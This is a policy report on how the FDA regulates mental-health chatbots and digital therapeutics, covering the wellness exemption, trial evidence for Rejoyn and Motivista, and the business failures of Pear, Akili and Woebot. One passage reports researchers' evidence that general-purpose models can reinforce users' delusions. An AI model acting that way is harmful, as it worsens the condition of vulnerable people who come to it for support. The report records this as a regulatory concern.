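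The FDA also states that falling under the policy "does not establish" that a product has been shown to be safe or effective. A company that advertised its compliance would give the same false impression as the patent medicine makers who printed "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act" on their labels.

### One chatbot, three sentences

A chatbot might ask about the user's day, teach breathing exercises, suggest a regular bedtime and help the user question gloomy thoughts. Its maker could advertise it in three ways. If the chatbot counts as low risk, regulators would likely treat each as follows.

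| Marketing sentence | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Talk through a hard day and manage your stress." | Not a device | The claim is about stress and mentions no disease |
| "Good sleep and relaxation habits, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety." | Perhaps a device, but the FDA does not intend to check | The claim names a condition but is limited to healthy habits |
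| "Treat your anxiety disorder with daily sessions." | A device that needs premarket review | The claim is to treat a disorder |

The stress claim has firmer legal protection than the "live well" claim. In the guidance, the FDA describes software that plays music to manage stress as "not a device function". For an app that reminds people to stay out of strong sunlight, which may help reduce the risk of skin cancer, it says only that this is a general wellness claim. A company that mentions a disease therefore appears to depend on the FDA's willingness to leave it alone, while a company that mentions only stress can also rely on an Act of Congress.

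Someone with an anxiety disorder could download the same chatbot after reading any of the three sentences and have the same conversation. But careful wording would not always protect the maker. If the chatbot ran an eight-week course and scored users on a clinical anxiety questionnaire, the FDA could treat that design as evidence that the maker intended it as a treatment, even if the advertisements mentioned only stress.

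### Treatment claims without review

*Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) describes apps that promote cognitive behavioural therapy while labelling themselves non-therapeutic. Woebot's website stated that the FDA had not evaluated the product and that it should "not replace clinical care". The same site advertised "easy-to-use therapeutic solutions" and noted that traditional care is not always available when people need it. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon worry that such messages produce a "therapeutic misconception", in which users overestimate the treatment they are getting.

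Woebot's site also called the product "a non-prescription medical device". A company can legally sell such a device without FDA review if the agency is exercising enforcement discretion. The FDA does so for software that offers patients with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when they feel more anxious, and for apps that send reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. It considers both low risk.

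In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA temporarily let companies sell software for treating psychiatric disorders without the 510(k) clearance it would normally have required, provided the software did not create an undue risk. This extended the approach of the wellness policy, but it was a larger concession because companies could openly claim to treat a disorder. The 2020 policy may explain how Woebot could call itself a device without having been reviewed. It lapsed in 2023, after the public health emergency ended, and companies then had to seek authorisation or stop making treatment claims.

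### Chatbots that make no health claim

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because there is no marketing claim to examine. But OpenAI knows that people turn to ChatGPT in distress, and has used advice from mental health professionals to help the chatbot recognise them and direct them to in-person care. Under the regulation on intended use, that knowledge could count as evidence of what ChatGPT is intended for. Relying too heavily on such evidence would be perverse, since a company that prepared for distressed users would look more like a medical-device maker than one that ignored them.

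The FDA has shown little interest in pursuing the question. According to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, discussed tools that are "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" in January 2026 and said, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He was talking about inaccurate answers, and a long conversation about despair may not count as simply providing information. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, the day after the FDA published its revised wellness policy, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

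Two months earlier, the agency's advisers had limited their discussion to products intended for mental health conditions. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the November 2025 meeting by excluding "broadly available generative AI tools". Several speakers raised the excluded products anyway. Two university researchers presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions. Sneha Dave, who runs the advocacy group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices because many young people with chronic conditions use them for mental health support.

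Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research objected to the boundary itself, arguing that wellness and mental health care overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. This is a serious difficulty for a test based on intended use, because the product's legal status stays the same when the user's condition changes.

Thomas Hull, a psychologist speaking for Slingshot AI, defended the existing policy and said that Ash fitted within it as a low-risk product. When John Torous, a committee member, asked how Slingshot separated wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose users and that they must combine it with professional care. Requiring professional care is odd for a product whose exemption depends on being unrelated to treatment, and users without other care cannot meet the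 requirement.

The FDA also invited written comments, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android* reviewed all 116. Some developers wanted the agency to keep wellness tools separate from products that make clinical claims. Clinicians' groups asked for a federal definition of "therapy", which the wellness policy does not provide.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests ranking products by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A ranking by risk would suit chatbots better than a test of marketing language, but the paper is about devices. Innolitics, a consultancy, notes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the paper does not address whether these ideas fit the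 agency's existing legal powers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. The agency could therefore consider a chatbot dangerous and still have no authority over it under device law.

### The dispute over intended use

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the FDA already has the authority it needs. Their example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI says "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". They respond that people will obviously use it to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor. They argue that if OpenAI has not built guardrails to prevent this, the omission is part of the product's design and so shows its intended use. They conclude that the FDA should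 have to act.

Under the regulation, a company cannot escape the definition just by printing a disclaimer, which supports an important part of their argument but not all of it. The regulation refers to uses a company knows about, not all those it could foresee, and provides only that such knowledge "may" show intent. Treating a missing guardrail as intent would also cover too much, including search engines, which do not stop people from diagnosing themselves. The FDA also does not have to act against every device; the section of the statute that contains the healthy-lifestyle exclusion preserves the agency's enforcement discretion.

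The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a pro-business advocacy group, interprets a company's knowledge more narrowly, arguing that knowing about an unapproved use should not be enough on its own to establish intent. It was writing about off-label use, in which doctors use an authorised product for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Under the regulation, a company does not intend an unapproved use of an authorised or exempt device solely because it knows that health care providers are using the device that way. This protection does not cover a chatbot that the FDA has never authorised and that members of the public use by themselves. The regulation leaves open whether knowledge alone would make such a chatbot a device.

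*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the opposite case, arguing that wellness chatbots teach coping skills, mindfulness and ways of reframing thoughts, and that their makers do not claim to treat any medical condition. Device rules would add costs, beginning with an annual registration fee of $11,423, and could make a cheap source of help more expensive during a shortage of therapists.

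The cost argument deserves weight, but the legal argument relies too heavily on the makers' claims, since the FDA can also consider a product's design and known uses. Reason further weakens the legal argument by citing a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built and tested. If relieving depression is a reason to keep these products available, it is hard to maintain that they have nothing to do with mitigating it. However, Therabot's results do not show what the makers of Ash or Wysa intend, and Reason is right that current policy protects a low-risk product whose claims and design are both limited to general wellness.

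Martin and Peile's reasoning applies better to some of the products Reason defends than to a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA could infer a purpose from a company's decisions to build a chatbot around therapy techniques and advertise it to people who feel low. OpenAI has made fewer such choices with ChatGPT. Yet the wellness policy most clearly protects the purpose-built product, provided its maker describes it carefully.

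### The precedent of dietary supplements

Congress drew a similar line for supplements in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA). A supplement maker may claim that its product affects the structure or function of the body, or improves general well-being, but not that it treats a disease. A seller of St John's wort can therefore say that the herb supports a positive mood but not that it treats depression. Many customers probably hear the same promise in both. The rule blocks the crudest claims and would bar Cancerine's label, which the Supreme Court let stand in 1911, but sellers also learn from it which words to avoid.

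In some respects, supplement makers have more duties than makers of wellness chatbots. They must have evidence that a structure or function claim is truthful and not misleading, and must notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling a product with that claim. The label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". The general wellness policy requires no notification or disclaimer. The FTC regulates advertising for both kinds of product.

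A similar disclaimer may do little for chatbot users. In 2015 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed research on the supplement disclaimer in the journal *Health Affairs* and concluded that it did not reliably communicate its message. A chatbot can repeat its notice during a conversation, where the user is more likely to see it than small print on a bottle. But if the user then describes a panic attack and the chatbot responds with an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, the user has good reason to think the notice was a formality.

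## What did digital therapeutics have to prove?

A company that sells software as a treatment for an anxiety disorder, rather than just as help with stress, normally has to show the FDA evidence first. For recent psychiatric apps, that evidence has included randomised trials. But the standard is looser than the one Congress set for drugs in 1962, and in 2024 the FDA cleared a depression app whose main trial had missed its primary endpoint.

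### The first device and its successors

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a device in class III, the riskiest, generally needs premarket approval, which is based on evidence about that particular product. A device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III by default, even if its risk is low. De Novo classification lets the maker of a new device with low to moderate risk ask for a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it creates a category for the device and can write rules, called special controls, for everything in that category.

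Later makers can seek 510(k) clearance. They must name a device already on the market, called the predicate, and show that their own has the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

Pear Therapeutics took its app reSET through FDA's De Novo process in 2017. The app delivers 62 lessons over 12 weeks to people in outpatient treatment for addiction, mainly to drugs other than opioids. FDA's *Classification of the Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device for Psychiatric Disorders* (2017), an order issued that December, put this type of software in class II, the middle of three device classes. According to Innolitics' *Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device For Depressive Disorders*, the resulting regulation, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers only prescription software that provides computerised therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised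 outpatient treatment. A chatbot that people download and use by themselves would not fit that description, so a maker who wanted to sell one as a treatment would probably need its own De Novo classification.

The special controls have three parts. First, the maker must supply clinical data that describe a validated behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate the software's version of it. Second, the maker must document the software in detail, test it and analyse its hazards. Third, the labels must warn that the product is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication, according to FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*. Physicians must also get a summary of the clinical testing.

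The clinical-data rule does not mention randomisation, a control group or a primary endpoint, though FDA staff look for them. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a presentation by the official who signed the two most recent clearances discussed below, lists a randomised trial with a reasonable control arm, good blinding, defined endpoints and enough time to show a benefit. But staff expectations leave the agency more room for judgement than a written requirement would.

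| Product | Year | Route | Authorised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | 2017 | De Novo | Substance use disorders: to increase abstinence and keep patients in treatment |
| Somryst | 2020 | 510(k) | Chronic insomnia |
| EndeavorRx | 2020 | De Novo | ADHD in children: to improve attention on computer-based tests |
| Rejoyn | 2024 | 510(k) | Symptoms of major depression in adults taking an antidepressant |
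| SleepioRx | 2024 | 510(k) | Chronic insomnia |
| DaylightRx | 2024 | 510(k) | Generalised anxiety disorder |
| Motivista | 2026 | 510(k) | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia |

EndeavorRx, a video game, needed its own category, which the FDA formally set out in *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024). The FDA has since admitted a nonprescription version for adults to that category.

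The FDA interprets "equivalent" broadly here. Otsuka named reSET as the predicate for Rejoyn, so the FDA treated a depression app built around a memory game as equivalent to a course of lessons for addiction. Click Therapeutics then named Rejoyn as the predicate for Motivista, which treats schizophrenia. The three products share a legal category and a general method, but evidence that one works gives very little reason to think the others do. The FDA therefore has to rely almost entirely on its demand for clinical data to separate useful apps from useless ones.

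### Rejoyn: a near miss

Rejoyn's main component is a memory exercise in which the user watches a series of faces showing different emotions and then recalls their order. The exercise is meant to improve working memory for emotional material, which researchers think may be impaired in depression. Users complete 18 exercises and 18 short lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy over six weeks, and text messages reinforce the lessons.

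The FDA (2024) published Otsuka's own summary of the evidence with the clearance letter. Researchers screened 1,034 people for the Mirai trial and randomised 386 adults with major depression who were already taking antidepressants. About half got Rejoyn. The others got a sham app with no therapy lessons and a similar memory task that used shapes instead of faces. The sham task took the same time and attention as the real one, and the researchers did not tell participants which app they expected to work. Staff contacted both groups every week and followed up with anyone who missed sessions.

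The primary endpoint was the change after six weeks on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a 60-point scale on which participants started at about 28. Otsuka had decided in advance to base the main analysis on people who had completed at least one session and had at least one later assessment, which left 354 of the 386. Among them, Rejoyn users improved 1.78 points more than sham users.

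If Rejoyn were no better than the sham, a difference that large in either direction would turn up by chance about 5.7% of the time. Otsuka had set the limit at 4.9%, so the trial missed its primary endpoint. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 3.60-point advantage for Rejoyn to a 0.05-point advantage for the sham, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

Several other analyses favoured the app:

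| Measure | People analysed | Rejoyn improvement | Sham improvement | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRS (primary) | 354 | 9.03 | 7.25 | 1.78 | 0.057 |
| MADRS | All 386 | 8.78 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 0.021 |
| PHQ-9, patients' own ratings | 354 | 6.68 | 5.10 | 1.58 | 0.003 |
| CGI-S, clinicians' overall rating | 354 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.010 |

The analysis of all 386 people has some merit. Statisticians often prefer to count everyone who was randomised, because dropping people afterwards can make the groups less alike. But the researchers had to estimate the missing scores, and Otsuka had not chosen this analysis as the main test. Naming a primary endpoint is supposed to stop researchers from switching to whichever analysis came out better.

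Otsuka did not adjust for the number of other tests it ran, so one or two could have come out positive by chance. The result on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, is harder to dismiss because it would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for ten tests. Participants filled it in without knowing which app was supposed to help.

These results suggest that Rejoyn probably does a little more than the sham. The small size of the benefit is the bigger weakness, since sham users improved about four-fifths as much as Rejoyn users. The two groups' average scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, ended less than two points apart. According to Otsuka's summary, depression in the Rejoyn group fell from "moderately severe" to "mild", while the sham group reached only "moderate". Those labels make the gap look larger because the averages fell on either side of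 the cutoff between "mild" and "moderate".

In a later analysis, 45% of people using Rejoyn and 35% of those using the sham had improved by at least 10 MADRS points, a change large enough to matter to a patient. That is roughly one extra person in every eleven, and the difference could still have been due to chance. By week ten, the sham group had closed part of the gap on the main scale, leaving a difference of about one point, which was not clinically significant according to the summary.

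The safety results were reassuring. Investigators attributed no adverse events to Rejoyn, and six of its users reported clinically important suicidality during treatment, compared with nine in the sham group. But the participants were a fairly narrow group, since 86% were women and the trial excluded people at high risk of suicide, according to Psychiatric News' *Rejoyn* (2024).

### Motivista: a clearer result

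The negative symptoms of schizophrenia include loss of motivation, pleasure and interest in other people. They can disable a patient even when medication controls the hallucinations and delusions, and the FDA has approved no drug specifically for them. Motivista is a 16-week app that sets patients small goals, teaches social skills and challenges beliefs such as expecting to fail.

*Effectiveness, Engagement, and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* (2025), the published plan for the therapeutic's trial, explains why a good control mattered. An earlier schizophrenia app, PEAR-004, looked effective in a small study with no control group, but in a larger randomised trial it did no better than a control app. Another app, Actissist, did no better than software that only monitored symptoms.

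The researchers gave Motivista's control group an app with educational material about schizophrenia and a daily check-in. They called both apps "the study app" and told participants that the study was comparing two programs, either of which might or might not work. They paid participants for attending visits but not for using the software. The people who rated symptoms did not know who had which app.

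The FDA (2026) cleared Motivista on 30 July and published Click's summary of the results. The trial randomised 457 people, 227 to Motivista and 230 to the control. The primary endpoint was the change in a nine-item interview score for motivation and pleasure, with a maximum of 36. After 16 weeks, the score had fallen by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control. The difference of 2.6 points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.0 and a p-value of 0.0003, so the trial met its primary endpoint.

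Click's summary does not give a standardised effect size, but the width of the confidence interval allows an estimate of about 0.36 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much patients' results varied. The same calculation for Rejoyn's primary analysis gives about 0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

Of the 457 participants, 57 (about one in eight) had no assessment after the start of the trial, so the main analysis could not include them. Of these, 31 were in the Motivista group and 26 in the control group. Click tested whether the missing data might have created the result, first by estimating the missing scores and then by assuming that these participants had done worse than the others. Click reports that both checks supported the finding.

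Motivista users opened their app on 61% of days, compared with 72% in the control group, and fewer of them completed the programme as planned (119 against 152). This counts against the idea that Motivista did better merely because it kept people busier. It also suggests that Motivista took more effort to use, which could be a problem outside a trial, where nobody checks whether people keep using it.

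Adverse events were less common with Motivista (7.9%) than with the control (11.7%). One Motivista user had two short psychotic episodes. The investigator considered them possibly related to the app because of their timing, while Click attributed them to the normal course of the illness. Seven Motivista users and four control users had suicidal thoughts or behaviour during the trial. Those numbers are too small to show a difference or rule one out.

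Investigators linked no serious adverse events to the app. But the safety analysis included only 228 users, so the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 76. A trial of this size can't detect a rare harm, so the makers of cleared devices must also report serious problems after sale.

The trial excluded people who had recently had psychotherapy, had prominent hallucinations or delusions, or were at risk of suicide. The clearance covers people aged 18 to 21, but only four participants were that age. Click argued that schizophrenia works the same way in slightly older adults and that doctors would be supervising the younger patients. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for people at the age when schizophrenia often begins still comes mostly from those slightly older adults.

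### Has the FDA accepted weak evidence?

John Torous told Psychiatric News in 2024 that in one of the key analyses, Rejoyn's users had improved no more than those with the placebo app. Both groups had got better, so he asked, "what is the active ingredient here?" He suggested a "digital placebo effect", in which people improve partly because they trust their phones and expect them to help. The weekly contact with staff may also have helped. Torous's description of the result is a little too strong, since it leaned towards Rejoyn. But his question is a good one, because the trial didn't show whether the faces, the lessons or both produced the small extra benefit.

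Julia Tartaglia, a psychiatrist in training, pointed out that nobody is sure what a good sham for a digital therapeutic looks like. If a memory game with shapes does patients some good, comparing the real app with it will make the app look less effective than it is.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the FDA's approach more broadly. Abrams, in *Testimony to FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee*, accused the agency of clearing digital devices "with limited review or despite emerging concerns". His example was EndeavorRx, a computer game for ADHD that he said did little or nothing for most symptoms. The wording of the authorisation partly supports him. The FDA authorised the game to improve attention as measured by a computer test, and a parent is likely to care more about what happens at school. Abrams wants new AI therapy devices to start in class III and be tested in large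 randomised trials with strong comparison groups. He also objects to the agency saying its job is to "facilitate innovation".

Diana Zuckerman told the same meeting that 510(k) review is unsuitable for AI therapy, according to the FDA's minutes. She wanted De Novo or premarket approval, with randomised trials. For the existing category, the choice of route may matter less than she implies, since Rejoyn and Motivista both went through 510(k) and had randomised, blinded trials. The weak point is how the FDA handles a disappointing trial, because the regulation requires a maker to validate its therapy but leaves the agency to decide whether narrowly missing the primary endpoint is good enough.

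Dror Ben-Zeev, a psychologist at the University of Washington, defended the cleared apps in the Psychiatric News article. Clinicians had asked for regulation of a market with thousands of untested products, and he thought it unhelpful to then dismiss the few that had gone through regulatory review as not promising enough. With so many people in need, he argued, a safe product that helps at least some deserves consideration. The FDA's list of risks for this category supports part of his case. Scott names three: a treatment that does not work while the condition gets worse, a software failure that delays access, and incorrect use.

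The first risk is more serious for patients who receive no other care. Unlike diabetics who took Banbar in place of insulin, Rejoyn's users are supposed to keep taking their antidepressants and seeing a clinician, so if the app doesn't help, they mostly lose time and money. That makes it reasonable to accept weaker proof, but only while patients use the app in addition to their other care. It would not justify accepting weaker proof for a chatbot meant for people with no other care.

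The quality of the comparison is the stronger defence. Otsuka and Click both tested their products against another app, and participants did not know which one the researchers favoured. Few chatbots have been tested this way, and a product that has beaten only a waitlist might well have done no better against a sham than Rejoyn did. At the 2025 meeting, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital products for insurers and employers, reported good results for several kinds of mental health software. Torous raised the concern that many of the underlying studies had used waitlists or inactive controls. The institute's Caroline Pearson accepted the concern and offered him results broken down by type of control.

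### What clearance certifies

Clearance means the FDA has found a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale, for the use stated on its label. For psychiatric software, it also means the agency has reviewed clinical data and software documentation. The company can sell the product as long as it registers with the FDA, follows manufacturing rules and reports serious problems. The company must also document changes to the software, and some changes require a new clearance.

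The FDA does not certify that a cleared app works without other treatment, helps the kinds of people its trial excluded, outperforms a therapist or a cheaper app, or has a lasting benefit. Rejoyn's label also has to make clear that the app does not monitor symptoms and can't alert the prescriber if the patient gets worse, though some patients might assume it does both.

Clearance is not the same as approval, and under FDA rules, a company that suggests otherwise is misbranding its device.

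FDA review also makes the evidence public. Anyone can read in the FDA's database that Rejoyn missed its primary endpoint, and Psychiatric News took its figures from the summary that Otsuka prepared for clinicians. The maker of a wellness chatbot can keep the results of a disappointing trial private.

### No generative-AI therapist on the list

The FDA had not authorised any generative-AI product for a mental health condition by September 2026. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of AI-enabled devices on 29 September and counted 1,614 authorisations, none for such a product. Moen writes for Veisund, which has its own app. The FDA had cleared Motivista two months earlier, but it delivers planned lessons and activities rather than holding open-ended conversations.

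FDA had authorised no generative AI devices for mental health uses. Its paper for the advisory meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), said that no AI-enabled device had been authorised for these uses, which was too broad if autism counts. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the agency's own list, and an FDA official presented autism aids at the meeting as examples of authorised diagnostic tools.

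The existing special controls would not be enough for a chatbot that composes its own replies. They depend on a reviewer being able to examine the therapy in advance, and the three risks they address do not include the software giving a patient dangerous advice. Scott's presentation included a table of hazards for generative-AI therapy, with a column for ways to control them. For a missed suicidal crisis, she suggested an escalation plan and automatic detection of emergencies, followed by a question mark. For harmful or incorrect therapy, and for physical illnesses that the software mistakes for psychiatric ones, the column contained only a question mark.

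The agency plans guidance on the clinical evidence that digital mental health treatments should have, but Moen found it listed among documents "under construction", with no publication date. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that a policy on generative AI in medical devices was also still to come.

In the meantime, AI therapists have a route to patients without FDA clearance. Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, companies can ask the agency not to enforce its premarket requirements while they collect data from real use. The products must work alongside clinician-supervised treatment, and the programme covers conditions including depression and anxiety. In August 2026 the FDA admitted two mental health companies, SonderMind and Limbic, according to MedTech Dive.

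Limbic's Unpacked is an AI voice agent that gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Clinicians oversee the sessions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, Innolitics considers it the first generative-AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge under such an arrangement.

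TEMPO lets patients use a product before it is proven to work, the reverse of the order the FDA required of Rejoyn and Motivista. Clinical oversight and a limited group of patients make this less risky than an open launch, and real use could reveal problems that a small trial would miss. But data from real use will not show whether Unpacked works unless Limbic also has a fair comparison group. PEAR-004 stopped looking effective when researchers tested it against one.

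## Why did digital therapeutics struggle to sell?

FDA authorisation let a company sell software as a treatment, but it did not oblige anyone to pay for the software. Pear Therapeutics and Akili both obtained authorisation and then could not find enough paying customers. Woebot spent years seeking authorisation and gave up. Companies that called similar products wellness apps could sell them without paying for a review.

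### Pear Therapeutics

Pear, the maker of reSET, planned to sell software the way drug companies sell pills, with doctors prescribing it and insurers paying for it. It launched reSET in 2018, reSET-O for opioid addiction in 2019 and Somryst for insomnia in 2020. In late 2021 it went public by merging with a listed shell company, in a deal that Fierce Biotech's *Cut to the core* puts at $1.6 billion. Pear had hoped to raise $400 million in cash from the merger but got $175 million, according to AIS Health's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*.

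Few insurers agreed to pay for digital therapeutics. In October 2022 Pear could name about ten states, a few Blue Cross Blue Shield plans and one other insurer that covered at least one of its products. Medicare covered none of the products. *Pear Therapeutics’ Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford business school case study, reports that most of the company's revenue came from state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes. Patients without coverage could buy Somryst for about $899.

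Pear took in $12.7 million in 2022. It spent $48 million on research and $79.6 million on selling and administration. Its operating loss was $123.4 million. Even if the research had cost nothing, Pear would still have lost about $75 million, so the cost of producing evidence can't have been its only problem. In early 2023 it tried to raise up to $150 million by selling shares, but had raised only $980,000 by the end of March. On 7 April it filed for bankruptcy and laid off 170 people, 92% of its full-time staff, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Digital Therapeutics Provider Files for Bankruptcy, Cuts 92% of Workforce*. It also stopped accepting prescriptions and providing refills.

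Corey McCann, Pear's chief executive, mainly blamed insurers, who he said could refuse to pay for therapies that were "clinically necessary, effective, and cost-saving". Most insurers did not pay, but the record doesn't show that they were wrong. According to Tai and colleagues, insurers wanted studies comparing the apps with other mental health care and an analysis of whether the apps would save money, neither of which the FDA had required. In January 2021, Pear's partner, the drug company Novartis, also published the failed trial of Pear's schizophrenia app, PEAR-004. Medtech Insight's *Pear Therapeutics Files For Bankruptcy, Hopes To Find Buyer For PDT Assets* reports that McCann acquired the reSET assets at the bankruptcy auction, so he evidently still saw some value in the business.

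### Akili

Akili's game EndeavorRx, which the FDA authorised in June 2020 for children with ADHD, sold far less than Pear's apps. Doctors wrote 4,558 prescriptions for it in 2022. AIS Health reports that families paid for 94% of these themselves and that insurers reimbursed 3%, or about 137 prescriptions. Product revenue for the year was $323,000, or roughly $70 per prescription. In the third quarter, Akili had operating expenses of $24.5 million and sales of $82,000, according to CHADD's *Akili cuts 30% of staff*.

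In June 2023 Akili launched EndeavorOTC, a version for adults that needed no prescription. The app was free to download, with in-app purchases from $24.99 to $129.99. Three months later the company gave up on prescriptions. HBW Insight's *Akili Turns Heel, Goes ‘All In’ On OTC Model* reports that its chief executive, Eddie Martucci, blamed "the friction of a prescription model" and insurers' reluctance to pay for treatments other than drugs. By then EndeavorOTC had about 126,000 first-time downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many users bought anything.

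Even after the change, Akili announced in April 2024 that it was looking for a buyer and would lay off nearly half its staff. Virtual Therapeutics, which makes virtual reality software, then agreed to buy it for about $34 million. A merger like Pear's had valued Akili at about $1 billion two years earlier, according to Fierce Biotech's *ADHD game developer Akili Interactive to be taken private, after $34M sale*.

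Akili's second attempt partly tests Martucci's explanation. Selling directly to adults removed the need for a doctor or an insurer, but the company still could not sustain itself. This suggests that weak demand was another cause, although Akili was already short of money and had less than a year to build the new business.

### Woebot

Woebot was in a different position because it had operated since 2017 without FDA authorisation. Its maker had raised $114 million by 2021, according to pharmaphorum's *Digital mental health specialist Woebot raises $90m*. That year the FDA gave a separate Woebot product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but does not permit sales. The company never obtained authorisation, and it retired its main app on 30 June 2025.

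*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were to blame for the shutdown. The requirements were already a problem when Woebot relied on scripted replies. When the company tried to work out how to add generative AI, the FDA had published no guidance on how to test products based on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid the FDA.

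*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) also cites competition from language-model chatbots whose makers had not sought FDA authorisation. These could respond to almost anything a user wrote, while Woebot had to choose from prepared answers. If Woebot's maker switched it to a language model and still pursued medical use, it would need evidence for what was in effect a new product.

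The evidence that the FDA caused Woebot's closure is weaker than Darcy's account suggests. The company published no figures that would let us compare the cost of review with its other expenses, and the FDA did not order it to close the app. Woebot could probably have dropped its treatment claims and continued as a wellness chatbot, as many rivals had been from the start. But it would have had to give up the business it had spent years trying to build and compete for users with chatbots that were more fluent and often free.

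### Why buyers held back

Both companies' sales figures are strong evidence that insurers refused to pay. Doctors were also slow to prescribe. In a 2022 survey cited by AIS Health, 22% of responding health care providers had prescribed a digital therapeutic, while 87% said they would be interested. The extra work may account for part of the gap, since a doctor has to explain the software, help the patient start and find out who will pay.

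Patients often did not use the apps much, and an insurer could reasonably hesitate to pay several hundred dollars for software that a patient might abandon in the first week. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) describes one health system that offered mental health apps to more than a third of a million patients and reported low use by both patients and clinicians. The paper contrasts this with AI chatbots, which many people use for support without a clinician's suggestion.

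Tai and colleagues note that consumers balked at paying hundreds of dollars for products they considered similar to free or cheap apps. A person with insomnia could find sleep exercises in an app store for a few dollars, and most people don't make the effort to compare the evidence behind each product before downloading an app.

Investors had also expected too much too soon. Dan Mendelson, who runs the health investment arm of JPMorgan Chase, told AIS Health that companies had raised huge sums during a period of "unbridled optimism and very low interest rates". When interest rates rose, companies with large losses found it harder to raise more money.

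Avoiding the prescription route did not guarantee a profit. DarioHealth, which sold digital treatment programmes to health plans and employers without prescriptions, had more than twice Pear's revenue in 2022 but still made a net loss of $63.8 million. Earkick and Youper avoided the cost of FDA authorisation, but both disappeared from app stores in 2026. Cooper and colleagues overstate the danger of seeking FDA review when they write that most companies that did so for non-AI mental health tools went bankrupt during or soon after the process. Akili found a buyer, and Otsuka and Click obtained clearances after Pear had failed. Big Health was already selling to employers and health plans before the FDA cleared its insomnia and anxiety apps in 2024, so it did not have to wait for prescriptions to earn revenue.

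Insurers also had reason to question how much benefit they would be buying. Torous objected that many of the studies behind the Peterson Health Technology Institute's favourable findings had used waitlists or inactive controls. If "almost anything is superior to a waitlist control", as Torous and Cipriani write, relying on such trials will also overestimate a product's value for money. If a sham app would have produced most of the improvement, an insurer that pays for the real one is paying mainly for a benefit it could have had for almost nothing.

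### Attempts to pay for proof

Medicare was slow to pay for digital therapeutics. In 2022 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, created a billing code for prescription behavioural software. The code gave insurers a common way to process claims but did not guarantee payment, even from Medicare. Private insurers often wait for a Medicare decision before making their own, so the delay also affected privately insured patients.

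Medicare introduced three more codes in January 2025, 21 months after Pear's bankruptcy. Clinicians can bill G0552 for supplying the software and helping the patient start, and G0553 and G0554 for the time they spend each month managing the treatment. They must use the software as part of a behavioural treatment plan. At first, the software also had to have FDA authorisation in reSET's category, but for 2026 CMS extended the codes to the category the FDA created for EndeavorRx.

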